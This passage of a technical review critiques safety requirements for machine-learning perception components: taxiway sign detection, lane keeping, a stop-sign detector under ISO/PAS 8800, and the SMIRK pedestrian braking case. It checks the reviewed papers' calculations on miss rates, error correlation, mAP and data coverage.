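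With the voting rule, the network can miss one image in ten and the component will still miss fewer than one sign in 5,000.

The threshold of six detections is a choice. Requiring seven would lower the limit on *p* to between 0.08 and 0.09, while requiring five would raise it to between 0.17 and 0.18. A low threshold looks attractive only because the calculation leaves out false alarms. Dmitriev and colleagues chose five detections and used a Poisson distribution to calculate a maximum miss rate of 0.19. By the binomial formula, that combination loses about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the target.

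### From a miss rate to a test set

Pai then connects *p* to something developers can measure. A model's generalisation error is its expected error on new inputs of the kind it will receive in use. If every wrong answer counts as 1 and every right answer as 0, the generalisation error is the probability of failure, so its limit is 0.124. Nobody can measure this error directly, because that would require every image the aircraft could encounter. Developers instead measure the miss rate on a test set, which Pai requires to be at most 0.1, or a recall of at least 0.9.

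The test set has to be big enough that the measured rate is unlikely to be far from the true one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, covers this. For *n* independent samples, the chance that the two rates differ by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2*n*ε²), whatever the distribution of the samples. Calling the acceptable chance δ and solving for *n* gives:

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

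Pai sets δ to 1 in 1,000 and ε to 0.012, half the gap between 0.124 and 0.1. Dividing ln(2/δ), which is 7.6, by 2ε², which is 0.000288, gives 26,393 independent samples. If the network misses 10% of them, its true miss rate is very probably below 11.2%, which is under the 12.4% limit. Halving ε would quadruple the number of samples.

This figure also depends on the independence assumption. ε comes from the gap between 0.124 and 0.1, and the 0.124 comes from the binomial formula, so a different assumption about how misses are related would lead to a different test set. Pai leaves robustness to later work and suggests giving failures on abnormal inputs a share of the permitted error.

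### The same sign, twelve times over

Pai concedes that the misses are not independent. The 12 images all show the same sign, in the same light and through the same lens, while the distance shrinks only from 85 to about 66 metres. If something about the sign causes a miss in the first image, it is probably still there in the second. *TRIM* (2026) provides some indirect evidence for this from driving. It describes a monitor that uses a lidar-based detector's internal activity to flag when the detector may be missing objects. The monitor worked better with a sequence of frames than with a single frame.

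Suppose that the network never detects 1% of No Entry signs, perhaps faded ones, and misses each of the others in 9.09% of images, independently. The average miss rate is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.0909, which is 0.1, as required. But the component loses every sign that the network never detects, so it loses just over 1 sign in 100 overall, about 50 times the target.

This can happen even if no sign is impossible to detect. Suppose the network misses 7% of images in good weather and 37% in bad, and a tenth of approaches are in bad weather. The average miss rate is again 0.1. Even if the misses within each approach are independent, the component loses 11% of signs in bad weather and 1.1% overall, which is 55 times the target. Pai discusses the risk that conditions drift over the years, and asks for a carefully described operational design domain so that *p* stays constant. But a mixture of easy and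 hard approaches causes this problem even if the mixture stays the same.

Differences of this size between conditions are realistic. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a road-scene detector that found 65% of people overall, 58% on rainy nights, and only 5 out of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. They consider a single failure probability with independent trials rarely adequate for learned components. Instead, they divide the operational design domain into situations, such as fog at dawn, and keep a separate estimate for each, whose uncertainty shrinks as results come in. Their method would expose the detector that struggles in bad weather, but it would help less with faded signs unless someone had made fading one of the conditions.

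The pattern of misses can also reduce the number of signs lost. If the network misses a fifth of signs in each of the first six images and none in the last six, its average miss rate is 0.1 and the component never loses a sign. At the other extreme, the misses could come in batches of seven, just enough to lose a sign each time. A miss rate of 0.1 means 1.2 misses per approach on average, enough to lose 1.2 ÷ 7, or 17%, of signs. A network that meets the per-image requirement could therefore lose between none and 17% of signs.

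### Which requirement catches the faulty detector

Pai replies that independence is assumed only to define the requirements. Testers must verify them on real image sequences, with whatever correlations those contain. There are ten requirements, several of which mirror each other, and the detector that always misses faded signs meets most of the ten.

| Pai's requirements | Detector that always misses 1% of signs |
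|---|---|
| 1 and 2: the component loses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000 | Fails, losing about 100 in 10,000 |
| 3 and 4: the voting rule confirms a sign after 6 detections and rejects it after 7 misses | Passes |
| 5 and 6: the network misses a sign in an image with probability of at most 0.1 | Passes |
| 7: the tolerable miss ratio does not exceed 0.187 | Depends on how testers read it |
| 8: the generalisation error is at most 0.124 | Passes |
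| 9 and 10: the miss rate in testing is at most 0.1, and recall at least 0.9 | Passes |

Requirement 7 is hard to interpret. Pai calculates the limit of 0.187 by adding one standard deviation to the mean number of misses in 12 images, then dividing by 12. If the limit applies to each approach, it would catch a sign that the network misses in all 12 images. But it would also rule out any approach with three or more misses, which a detector with independent misses at the permitted rate would produce 11% of the time. If the limit applies to the average, the faulty detector would pass. Testers could also repeat Pai's calculation with the mean and standard deviation from real sequences. The faulty detector would then score 0.22 and fail. This would be a simple check for clustered misses, though Pai does not explicitly describe it.

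Pai also argues more generally for the method. An ideal detector always leads to a confirmed sign, the worst possible detector never does, and random behaviour lies somewhere in between. Pai concludes that requirements based on random behaviour are the minimum, and that any component verified against them will meet the hazard target. This is trivially true if the verification includes Requirement 1, which is the hazard target. It is false for the per-image requirements alone, and the detector that misses faded signs is a counterexample. Detectors can't be ranked on a single scale from worst to ideal, because two of them can miss the same share of images and lose very different numbers of signs.

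The reply about real sequences therefore works only if somebody tests Requirement 1, which takes a lot of data. If a component loses no signs in *n* independent approaches, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below 2 in 10,000, they need about 15,000 approaches with no lost signs. The approaches also have to be varied, because thousands of runs past the same forty signs would provide little evidence of how the component handles a faded sign at another airport.

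The 26,393 samples are unsuitable for this check. If they are truly independent, each comes from a different approach, so there are no sequences of 12 to check. If they come in sequences of 12, they cover about 2,200 approaches. The faulty detector would lose about 22 signs in those approaches, where the target allows less than one. Counting lost signs would quickly reveal the problem, but a tester who counted missed images would measure a 10% miss rate and pass the network.

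Aviation engineers already knew that safety assessments needed to consider how a network's outputs are combined over time. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean, lists the integration of networks with filtering and tracking among the topics that deserved more work after their first project.

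It would help to write down the main requirement for the whole approach, including its deadline, and give it to the network's developers along with the per-image figure. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) extends a NASA tool to handle requirements of this kind. Engineers write a requirement in restricted English, and the tool translates it into a logical formula that analysis software can check. With this extension, an engineer could require that whenever a No Entry sign comes into range, the component shall, with a probability of at least 0.9998, confirm it within 1.2 seconds. Mavridou and colleagues deliberately attach the probability to the response and its deadline. If it applied to the whole sentence, a component that never confirmed a sign could still comply, provided that signs were rare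 enough.

### Keeping a car in its lane

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, deal with runs of errors directly. Their example is a function that keeps a car in the middle of its lane on a US highway. A network detects the lane markings in camera images, a tracker estimates how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers. The study is short and leaves the full derivations to follow-up work.

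The car is 1.8 metres wide and the lane 3.7 metres, so a centred car has 0.95 metres to spare on each side. It travels at 31 metres per second, about 112 km/h. The system safety requirement limits the probability that the car leaves the safe drivable area to below 1 in 100 million per hour. From this, Shahbeigi and colleagues derive a requirement on perception as a whole. The error in the car's estimated position shall not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 in a billion per hour.

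A second requirement limits how long the tracker may extrapolate from old detections without a new one. The limit is 0.94 seconds, which for the network becomes 94 frames without a detection. This implies a camera running at 100 frames a second. At that frame rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, during which the car covers 44 metres.

The form of these requirements improves on a bare miss rate. Shahbeigi and colleagues start with the conventional requirement that the detector output the lane positions whenever the markings are visible, but judge it insufficient for a learned component. Their template specifies the operating context, the metric and its limit, the number of inputs the limit covers, the permitted probability of failure, and the confidence. Pai's per-image requirements have no equivalent to the number of inputs. A developer who knows that the limit is 143 frames in a row knows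 to look for long runs of errors.

### Where the limit of 0.027 comes from

Shahbeigi and colleagues still need to tell the developers how many frames the network may get wrong. They allow a probability of 0.6 in a billion for 143 bad frames in a row. If frames were independent, and each was bad with probability *p*, the probability of such a run would be *p*¹⁴³, so *p* could be as high as 0.86. A lane detector that is wrong 86% of the time is unacceptable in a car, so independence is clearly the wrong assumption.

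They assume instead that errors tend to persist, and represent this with a failure rate that grows by a factor of 1.05. So *p* must start below 0.027, which means an accuracy of at least 0.973.

The paper does not print the formula, but a simple reconstruction gives the same number. Let the first frame be bad with probability *p*, the second with probability 1.05*p*, the third with probability 1.05²*p*, and so on. The probability that all 143 are bad is the product of these terms. Since the exponents of 1.05 run from 0 to 142 and add up to 10,153, the product is:

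*p*¹⁴³ × 1.05¹⁰¹⁵³

Setting this equal to 0.6 in a billion and solving for *p* gives 0.027.

If this reconstruction is right, the calculation has a serious flaw, because the probability of a bad frame passes 1 near frame 75 and reaches about 27 by frame 143. The product equals the target only because the impossible values in the second half cancel many of the small ones in the first. A natural repair is to cap the probability at 1. With the same growth factor, the initial *p* could then be as high as 0.24, nine times the published limit.

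The units also don't match. The perception requirement allows 4.7 failures per billion hours, while the calculation allows 0.6 per billion runs of 143 frames. An hour at 100 frames a second contains about 2,500 separate runs of that length, so the calculation allows about 1.5 failures per million hours, roughly 320 times the requirement. Dividing the hourly allowance among the runs would leave about 1.9 failures per trillion runs. With that figure in the reconstructed formula, *p* falls only from 0.027 to 0.026, so the mismatch barely affects the result, though it is odd that so large an error in the safety target matters so little.

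Shahbeigi and colleagues ultimately require an accuracy of 0.889 rather than 0.973. They cite safeguards elsewhere in the architecture and the results of offline validation, but give no calculation for the lower figure. It permits 11.1% of frames to be bad, about four times their own limit. The figure may be adequate, since it would satisfy the repaired version of the growth model, but the derivation doesn't show that it is.

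They also recognise that a probability cannot cover every failure. A blind spot or a gap in the training data can make the network fail with certainty, and they require developers to eliminate such failures. If validation finds any reproducible failure, the team must repeat the safety process. That rule would catch the equivalent of the faded signs, if the test data contained any. Taken literally, it might also prevent a team from ever finishing, because a fixed network always repeats its errors on the same image, and Werling and colleagues expect intensive testing of perception always to find more failures.

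### Recall, precision and position

Shahbeigi and colleagues get from accuracy to recall and precision by adding a limit on the share of frames in which the network reports no lane marking, whether or not there is one. The tracker can extrapolate for only 94 frames, so they calculate that at most 79.8% of frames may have no detection.

Assuming independent errors gives exactly this figure, since 0.798⁹⁴ is 0.6 in a billion. Applying the growth factor of 1.05 over 94 frames would instead give 8.3%. The two limits are therefore based on opposite assumptions about whether errors persist, although a missed lane marking counts toward both.

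From the two limits they derive a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995. The limits alone would permit a recall as low as 0.88 and a precision as low as 0.87, so the published thresholds must depend on something more. A network can also meet the thresholds and still exceed the limits. Suppose lane markings are visible in all of 1,000 frames, and the network finds them in 915 and reports nothing in the other 85. Its recall and accuracy are both 0.915 and its precision is 1, so it meets all three thresholds, but it is wrong on 8.5% of the frames, about three times the limit of 2.7%.

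The last threshold requires the mean squared error in the position of correct detections to be less than 0.66 metres, which is meant to match the limit on the car's estimated position. But squared error is measured in square metres, and a mean of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres. The limit on perception is also a maximum for any long run of frames, while this threshold is an average over all frames. The mismatch is probably a slip in a short paper, but a developer who took the number at face value would train the network to the wrong tolerance.

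### Estimating the error rate from the model upwards

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, also use fault trees to divide up a safety target, but they work mostly in the opposite direction, estimating the error rate a trained model will actually have in use.

The main example is an underwater robot that inspects pipelines and cables. Engineers first go through the data that pass between its parts and ask what would happen if a value were wrong, late or missing. A wrong value from the object detector, for instance, could bring the robot too close to a pipeline. They link each cause to its consequences in a chain of events and assemble the chains into fault trees. Then they try different probabilities for the basic failures until the unwanted event at the top is rare enough. The resulting misclassification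 probability is the model's target. If the model cannot reach it, the developers retrain the model or the engineers improve some other part.

Dong and colleagues suggest basing the tolerable hazard rate on the record of human divers and of people who steer underwater robots remotely. They warn that these data may not exist and urge the industry to collect them.

To estimate a model's actual error rate, they need an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input will occur in use. They divide the space of possible inputs into cells small enough that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. For each cell, they estimate how often inputs will fall into it and how often the model mislabels them. Multiplying these two estimates for each cell and adding up the results gives the probability that the model will mislabel the next random input. The same weighting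 raised the town car's miss rate in winter.

They first tried this on an artificial problem, where a model classified points in a square divided into 250 × 250 cells. The average error rate over all the cells was 0.30%. It rose to 0.49% when weighted by the operational profile, because inputs fell most often near the boundary between the two classes, where the model tended to make mistakes. The error rate on an ordinary test set had been 1.8%. For images there are far too many cells to evaluate them all, so they compress each image to a few numbers and evaluate a sample of cells.

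Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires substantial assumptions: the data represent real use, every cell has one correct label, and inputs are spread evenly within each cell. They doubt that any other method could be as rigorous with weaker assumptions.

Dong and colleagues' definition of the error rate also treats successive inputs as independent. An engineer could use their estimate as *p* in Pai's formula, but it would be no better than a test-set miss rate at predicting how often the network misses the same sign seven times. They leave detection timing and object tracking to future work. An engineer could combine the two methods by treating a whole approach to a sign, with all 12 of its images, as a single input. Successive approaches are much closer to independent than successive images, and the estimate would then be the rate at which the component loses signs, which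 the fault tree needs. This would take far more data, because each approach would provide one sample instead of 12.

### How much of each number comes from the hazard

The tolerable hazard rate has surprisingly little influence on the per-image figures. The binomial calculation for the taxiway signs can be repeated with different targets and assumptions about correlation.

| Target for lost signs | Relation between misses of the same sign | Permitted miss rate per image |
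|---|---|---|
| 20 in 10,000 | Independent | 0.18 |
| 2 in 10,000 | Independent | 0.124 |
| 0.2 in 10,000 | Independent | 0.087 |
| 2 in 10,000 | Correlation of 0.1 between any two images | 0.009 |
| 2 in 10,000 | No assumption | 0.00012 |

A target 100 times stricter only about halves the permitted miss rate, because losing a sign takes seven misses and, if misses are independent, the probability of that varies roughly with the seventh power of *p*.

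Correlation has a much larger effect. The row with a correlation of 0.1 uses the beta-binomial, a standard extension of the binomial formula in which each sign has its own miss rate. This correlation is weak, about the same as that of the detector that always misses 1% of signs, but it makes the requirement 14 times stricter. If engineers assume nothing about correlation, they have to allow for misses arriving in batches of seven, and the network may then miss only one image in about 8,600.

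In the lane example, the hazard target barely affects the per-image limit. Making the target ten times stricter lowers the reconstructed formula's result from 0.0270 to 0.0266. Without any target, so that a run of 143 bad frames could be certain, the formula would still require *p* to be below 0.031. Nearly all of the published limit comes from the growth factor of 1.05, for which Shahbeigi and colleagues give no source. Neither they nor Pai report measurements of how a detector's errors cluster. Until developers have those measurements for their own detector, they cannot trace a per-image requirement to the hazard with any confidence.

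## Metrics, robustness and coverage: a stop-sign detector worked through

A car that misses a stop sign may enter a junction without slowing down. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) traces this hazard through ISO/PAS 8800, from safety requirements on a sign detector to requirements on its training images. Hawkins, who is also the first author of AMLAS, wrote the use case for the British standards body, BSI. It covers one pass through a process that real projects would repeat many times, so its numbers are illustrative. They are still worth checking because developers who use it as a template will probably copy the form of these requirements.

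### Three safety requirements

Hawkins starts from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Together with the number of signs a car is likely to encounter, this gives the permitted probability of missing any one of them. Engineers also have to decide how many detections the decision-making software needs before it acts, and how far from the sign the car must be to stop comfortably. Three safety requirements for the ML component follow:

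- It shall detect stop signs on the car's planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- It shall place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The use case doesn't give the permitted number of misses or the number of detections needed, so nobody can check whether the 95% follows from them.

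The 95% applies to the pooled frames of all signs, so a detector that finds 19 signs in every frame and never finds the twentieth would comply. With such a detector, a car that met 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles could drive past five of them. If misses were independent from frame to frame, the car would practically never miss a sign completely, because at 50 km/h and 30 frames a second it receives more than 170 images of each.

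Pooling frames also gives more weight to the easy ones. Suppose a test driver approaches a sign at 50 km/h, brakes at 3 m/s² and waits at the line for three seconds with the sign still in view. The camera records about 330 frames. Only 73 were taken between 80 and 46 metres from the sign, where a self-driving car with the town car's delays would have to detect it to stop gently. A detector could miss all 73 frames at more than a fifth of the signs and still reach 95% overall.

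The limit on false detections is ambiguous. Read literally, it could permit them in up to 99% of frames. Hawkins presumably means that the detector must correctly report nothing in more than 99% of the frames without a sign. That still allows false detections in almost 1% of those frames, or about one every three seconds on average. A tracker could discard false detections that last a single frame. But the detector could also reach the same 1% by mistaking an advertising board for a stop sign throughout an 80-metre approach about once every ten minutes, and a tracker would probably accept the board as a real sign.

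### One score for all three

Hawkins then restates the three requirements as a single requirement that the model's mean average precision (mAP), a standard score for object detectors, shall be at least 0.90 for stop signs.

To calculate it, testers need a rule for which boxes count as correct. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a detector's box matches the labelled one. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0. If two boxes are the same size and one lies a third of its width to the side of the other, their IoU is 0.5. A detection counts as correct if its IoU reaches a chosen threshold. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, mention benchmarks that use 0.5 and 0.7.

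Testers then rank all detections by confidence and work down the list. At each correct detection, they calculate the precision so far. Average precision is the mean of these values over all the real signs, with a zero for every sign the detector never found. Suppose a test contains five signs, and the ranked detections are correct, correct, wrong, correct and correct. The precision at the correct ones is 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.8. The sign that the detector missed adds a zero, so the average precision is 3.55 ÷ 5, or 0.71. (Benchmarks differ slightly in how they smooth these values.)

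The "mean" in mAP is the mean over all object classes. For stop signs alone, mAP is the same as average precision, unless testers also average over several IoU thresholds, as some do. The use case specifies no IoU threshold.

### What a score of 0.90 allows

A detector can have an average precision of 0.90 and still violate any one of the three safety requirements. If it finds 90% of the signs, never finds the rest and raises no false alarms, its average precision is 0.90, but it falls short of the required 95% of frames. Raising the required average precision to 0.95 would not fully solve this, because the metric counts detections at every confidence level, while the car ignores those below its threshold.

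For false detections, suppose a test set has 1,000 images with a stop sign and 1,000 without. The detector finds 950 of the signs and reports 50 false detections in the images without signs, spread evenly through the confidence ranking. Precision is then about 0.95 throughout the ranking, and average precision is 0.95 × 0.95, or just over 0.90. The detector passes even though its false-detection rate is 5%, five times the limit. If the same 50 false detections came from only 200 images without signs, the rate would be 25% but average precision would not change.

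Position is even harder to infer from the score. Suppose a stop sign is 0.75 metres wide, the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and the car judges distance from the sign's apparent width. At 80 metres the sign is only 9.4 pixels wide. If the detector's box is centred on the sign but its sides are 29% too short, its IoU is 0.5 and the car would estimate the distance as 113 metres. To keep the error within 1.2 metres, the width must be correct to within about 0.14 pixels, an IoU of about 0.97. At 10 metres, an IoU of 0.80 would be enough. No single IoU threshold therefore corresponds to a 1.2-metre error at all distances, and at long range the car would need another source of distance, such as lidar or a map.

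Hawkins acknowledges that using a composite score requires understanding how it reflects each of its parts, and that developers must justify why 0.90 satisfies all three safety requirements, but the use case doesn't include that justification. For position, it proposes that developers show that any box whose IoU is too low for the mAP requirement also violates the distance requirement. This would prove that the mAP requirement rejects no acceptable boxes, but the safety case needs the converse, that every box too far from the true position also fails on IoU.

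The safety requirements are separate limits, and a low rate of false detections does not make up for driving past a stop sign. But Hawkins describes the limit on mAP as a way to set an acceptable trade-off between the measures. AMLAS, which Hawkins co-wrote, warns that relying too much on a single measure is likely to produce systems that meet the acceptance criteria but behave in unintended ways. Developers could avoid most of this problem by setting separate limits on recall, false detections and position error, each at the confidence threshold the car will use. They could keep mAP for comparing candidate models, where a single number is convenient.

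### The table of conditions

The robustness requirement states that the model shall achieve its mAP over a table of features and ranges.

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0°, 30°, 60° |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Share of the sign obscured | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

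"Over" could mean that testers calculate one score from images of all these conditions together, one for each of the 21 values in the table, or one for each of the 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations.

A detector can pass on a single overall score and still be nearly useless in some conditions. Suppose 5% of the test images show fog, and the detector finds 20% of the signs in those images and 94% in the others, with no false detections. Its average precision is 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.94, or 0.903, so it passes. Testers would find the problem if they calculated a separate score for fog.

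Separate scores for every combination would be far more informative, but they would need a lot of data. Even if the detector misses nothing, testers need 29 independent images to be 95% confident that it finds at least 90% of signs in one combination. For 1,728 combinations, that comes to about 50,000 images of stop signs. Scores for the 21 individual values need far fewer images, because every image counts toward six of them. As few as 116 well-chosen images could provide 29 for each value.

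### Five requirements for the data

Developers using AMLAS have to consider whether their data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete, and Hawkins applies the same four criteria here. The use case gives five example data requirements and describes how developers could check a set of about 52,000 images from German roads against them.

| Data requirement | How the German images compare |
|---|---|
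| Images represent those from the vehicle's camera | A different camera, but with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| All road signs in the images are signs found on UK roads | Developers remove images of signs that do not apply in the UK |
| Each labelled box contains the entire sign, even if something obscures part of it | Trained staff label the images, and reviewers check a random sample |
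| Every sign in the UK regulations has an equal number of samples | Developers merge the rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs |
| Samples represent each viable combination in the table of conditions | Too few samples show heavy rain, so developers add synthetic ones |

Several of these checks do not fully show that the requirement is met. Removing German signs that are not valid in Britain does not add the British signs that Germany lacks. Merging the wildlife warnings balances the classes in the dataset, but the requirement was for each sign in the regulations. The images match the camera's resolution, but they come from a country that drives on the right, so signs and oncoming traffic will mostly be on the opposite side from where the car will encounter them.

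The labelling rule sets a minimum size for a stop-sign label but no maximum, so a box around the whole image would comply. This matters because testers calculate IoU against these labels. AMLAS's rule for pedestrian boxes has the opposite weakness, because it limits how large a box may be but not how small.

None of the five examples requires scenes without a sign. Hawkins mentions trees and advertising boards as things a detector might mistake for a stop sign, and one of the three safety requirements limits such mistakes. But the table lists only weather, light and the state of the sign, so a dataset could contain every combination in it and still have no advertising boards.

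### What "viable" and synthetic images can repair

The dataset has 43 classes of sign, which gives 43 × 1,728 = 74,304 combinations. That is less than one image per combination on average, even before developers set aside a fifth of the images for internal testing. If the images were divided equally among the classes, about 1,200 would show stop signs, fewer than the 1,728 combinations for that sign alone.

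The word "viable" lets developers leave out combinations that cannot occur, such as sun glare in the dark. Ruling out all glare in the dark would reduce the 1,728 combinations to 1,296, though headlights can dazzle a camera too. But 1,200 images can provide 29 test images each for only 41 combinations, even if developers keep none for training, so they would have to exclude about 98% of the table as not viable. The use case does not define the term, so a team short of data might be tempted to exclude combinations that are merely rare or hard to photograph. Low sun in heavy rain may seem impossible, for example, but it can occur when a shower passes at sunset.

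Covering every pair of conditions is a more realistic goal. The table contains 183 pairs, such as dense fog with a half-hidden sign, and a dataset could easily include them all. But that dataset could still omit dangerous combinations of three conditions, such as fog, low light and an obscured sign. Hawkins adds verification images with this combination on the advice of domain experts, because people and earlier autonomous systems find such combinations difficult.

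Hawkins fills the remaining gaps with synthetic images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. These images can bring the number of samples up to the requirement and may well improve the model's performance in bad weather. They cannot add variety in the signs, since a foggy copy of an image shows the same sign at the same junction. They also cannot show how the real camera behaves with water on its lens, unless somebody has compared the synthetic rain with real rain. Hawkins uses altered images for verification too, where real ones are unavailable. If the same software generates rain for training and testing, a good result may only mean that the model has learned to handle that software's rain.

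The fog test has a similar problem. Hawkins wants to show that the model spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The test adds more and more artificial haze to the images, and the chosen model keeps its mAP of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. But the use case reports no test of human drivers on those images, and it does not specify whether 0.5 counts as low, medium or high fog in the table.

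Suppose a level of 0.5 means that the fog removes half of the contrast. In real fog, the loss of contrast increases with distance. If visibility is defined as the distance at which 5% of contrast remains, a sign 80 metres away loses half its contrast when visibility is about 350 metres, while a sign 20 metres away loses half only when visibility falls to about 86 metres. The same haze level represents moderate fog for the distant sign and thick fog for the near one. A requirement in metres of visibility would be easier to relate to the operational design domain, especially if the vehicle's engineers respond to the test by limiting the fog in which the car may drive, which Hawkins suggests as one option.

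### Three views of robustness

AMLAS separates robustness requirements from performance requirements. One example, from Hawkins and colleagues, is that the component shall perform as required throughout the defined range of lighting. This makes a team consider lighting, which an accuracy figure doesn't. But the example contains no number, so any ambiguity in the performance requirement remains, including whether an average is enough.

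Shahbeigi and colleagues take a different approach in their lane-keeping study. They divide the operational design domain into partial operational domains, each a specific set of conditions, and repeat the performance requirements for each one. A team might start with a sunny motorway, then add the same motorway in rain, and continue until the partial domains together cover everything relevant to the model. Engineers leave out attributes that do not affect the model, such as air temperature for a lane detector, and record the omission. A robustness requirement is then a performance requirement with a stated context, so a tester knows exactly which images to use.

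The method still depends on how the team combines conditions. Shahbeigi and colleagues represent each partial domain as a tree of attributes and merge the trees as they go. If one domain is sunny by day, another rainy by day and another clear at night, the merged tree will list rain and night, although no domain contained rain at night. Varying one feature of the stop-sign table at a time would take only 16 partial domains, while covering every combination would take 1,728. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the detailed specification of partial domains to future work, which will have to address how to combine conditions.

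Pai argues that a lack of robustness usually reflects a defect in the description of the inputs. If a model fails on a disturbed or abnormal image, the operational design domain and the expected distribution of inputs should have included such images. Aviation engineers already treat poor robustness in ordinary software as a sign of inadequate requirements.

Suppose thick fog affects 1% of images and a detector misses every sign in them. If thick fog has its own partial domain, the detector fails at once. Under an AMLAS requirement, the result depends on whether testers calculate a separate score for fog. Pai's scheme applies one error limit to normal and abnormal inputs together. Fog adds only 0.01 to an error rate that may reach 0.124, so the detector can pass the per-image requirement. Pai's limit on lost signs would reveal the failure if testers checked it. Pai's argument is a good reason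 to include fog in the domain description, but fog then still needs its own limit.

### Human vision as the standard

All three approaches leave open how much fog, rain or blur a model should tolerate. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2022) uses human vision as the standard, basing reliability requirements on image changes that matter for safety but do not affect how well people recognise what the image shows. If people can still recognise a stop sign through a given amount of haze, the model should still detect it.

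This would give the fog test in the BSI use case the human comparison it lacks, and the limit would come from an experiment rather than a developer's guess. It would also catch failures that look absurd to people, such as a detector that stops recognizing a sign after a slight change in brightness. The standard is less useful where people also perform badly. In dense fog a driver may miss the sign too, and the model would then not be required to detect it, even though the car still has to stop. Recognizing a sign in a still image is also easier than recognizing it while driving, so a developer would have to decide which human performance to measure.

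### Weighting errors by danger

A sign that the car is about to pass matters more than one on a distant side road, but recall and mAP count them equally. Volk and colleagues propose a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for this difference. They tested it on detectors that are now old, such as YOLOv3.

The score starts from the usual measures of detection and tracking quality, with stricter requirements for the bounding boxes around nearby objects. The calculation then predicts where the car and every other road user will be over the time the car needs to brake, plus 10%. If an undetected object comes closer than a set safety distance, that frame's score is multiplied by a factor for the likely harm: 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries, 0.5 for a risk of serious injuries and 0 for a probable death. Slow detection lowers the score further.

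In one street scene, a detector found five of nine objects with no false positives, giving a precision of 100% and a recall of 56%. One of the objects it missed was a cyclist on a collision course, so its safety score was 0. Volk and colleagues had created the conflict by increasing the speeds in the recording. The safety score can also be higher than recall. On a simulated country road with only two objects, two detectors had recalls of 0.60 and 0.14 but safety scores of 0.78 and 0.79, because the object they mostly missed was too far away to matter.

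The factors are judgements, and nothing connects them to a tolerable hazard rate. The verbal ratings are also generous. A score of 0.48 counts as "good" on the proposed scale, but YOLOv3 got that score on recordings of real traffic in which it found 60% of objects. A more basic problem for the stop-sign detector is that the score measures danger by what the car might hit, whereas the danger of missing a stop sign comes from the traffic at the junction. Developers would have to include that traffic in the score, or score an error by how it changes the planner's decision.

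### A complete safety case for pedestrian braking

For *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built an emergency braking system called SMIRK, wrote a full AMLAS safety case for its learned component, and published the code, data and test results. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and they kept its domain very small: a country road on a clear day, a car travelling at up to 70 km/h, and at most one pedestrian.

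When the radar reports an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, which Borg and colleagues call a safety cage, checks whether the object looks like the training data. The system brakes only if both checks succeed. The cage is meant to prevent braking for things that are not people.

The requirements include 93% accuracy. Borg and colleagues took this figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked it in a feasibility study and in system tests. The requirements also limit repeated misses, which most of the requirements in the BSI use case do not. An independent team tested the model on about 209,000 images.

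| Requirement | Detector alone | Detector with safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| Identify at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss no more than 7% within 50 metres | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| No more than 0.1% false positives per image within 80 metres | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Miss a pedestrian at most once in five consecutive images, in 99% of such sequences | 99.87% | 97.7% |

The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, where the limit was 50, and the slowest image took 52 milliseconds, where the limit was 100.

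SMIRK does not meet all its requirements as written, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it does. The detector alone produces too many false positives. Adding the safety cage removes false positives but also rejects real people, which raises the share of five-image sequences with repeated misses to 2.3%, above the 1% that the requirement allows. The results table gives the limit as 3%, and the paper does not explain the change.

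The cage added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres of the car. The breakdown by type of pedestrian shows that 2,546 of them were images of a single figure, a male construction worker. The training images had contained three figures in casual or business clothes. Recall for the worker fell from 99.9% to 96.2%, while recall for the woman in the test images hardly changed. In operation, an object that the cage rejects once stays rejected, so one wrong decision could keep the car from braking for a person for the rest of the approach. SMIRK did brake in all four simulated scenarios that included the worker. But a car is particularly likely to find road workers standing in the road, and the overall results did not reveal the problem.

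Only 0.5% of the images showed pedestrians partly outside the camera's view. SMIRK missed 22% of these pedestrians, which barely affected the average. Borg and colleagues recorded this weakness in their log of erroneous behaviour and called it expected. A person at the edge of the image may be about to step in front of the car, so a separate limit on the miss rate for these pedestrians would be reasonable.

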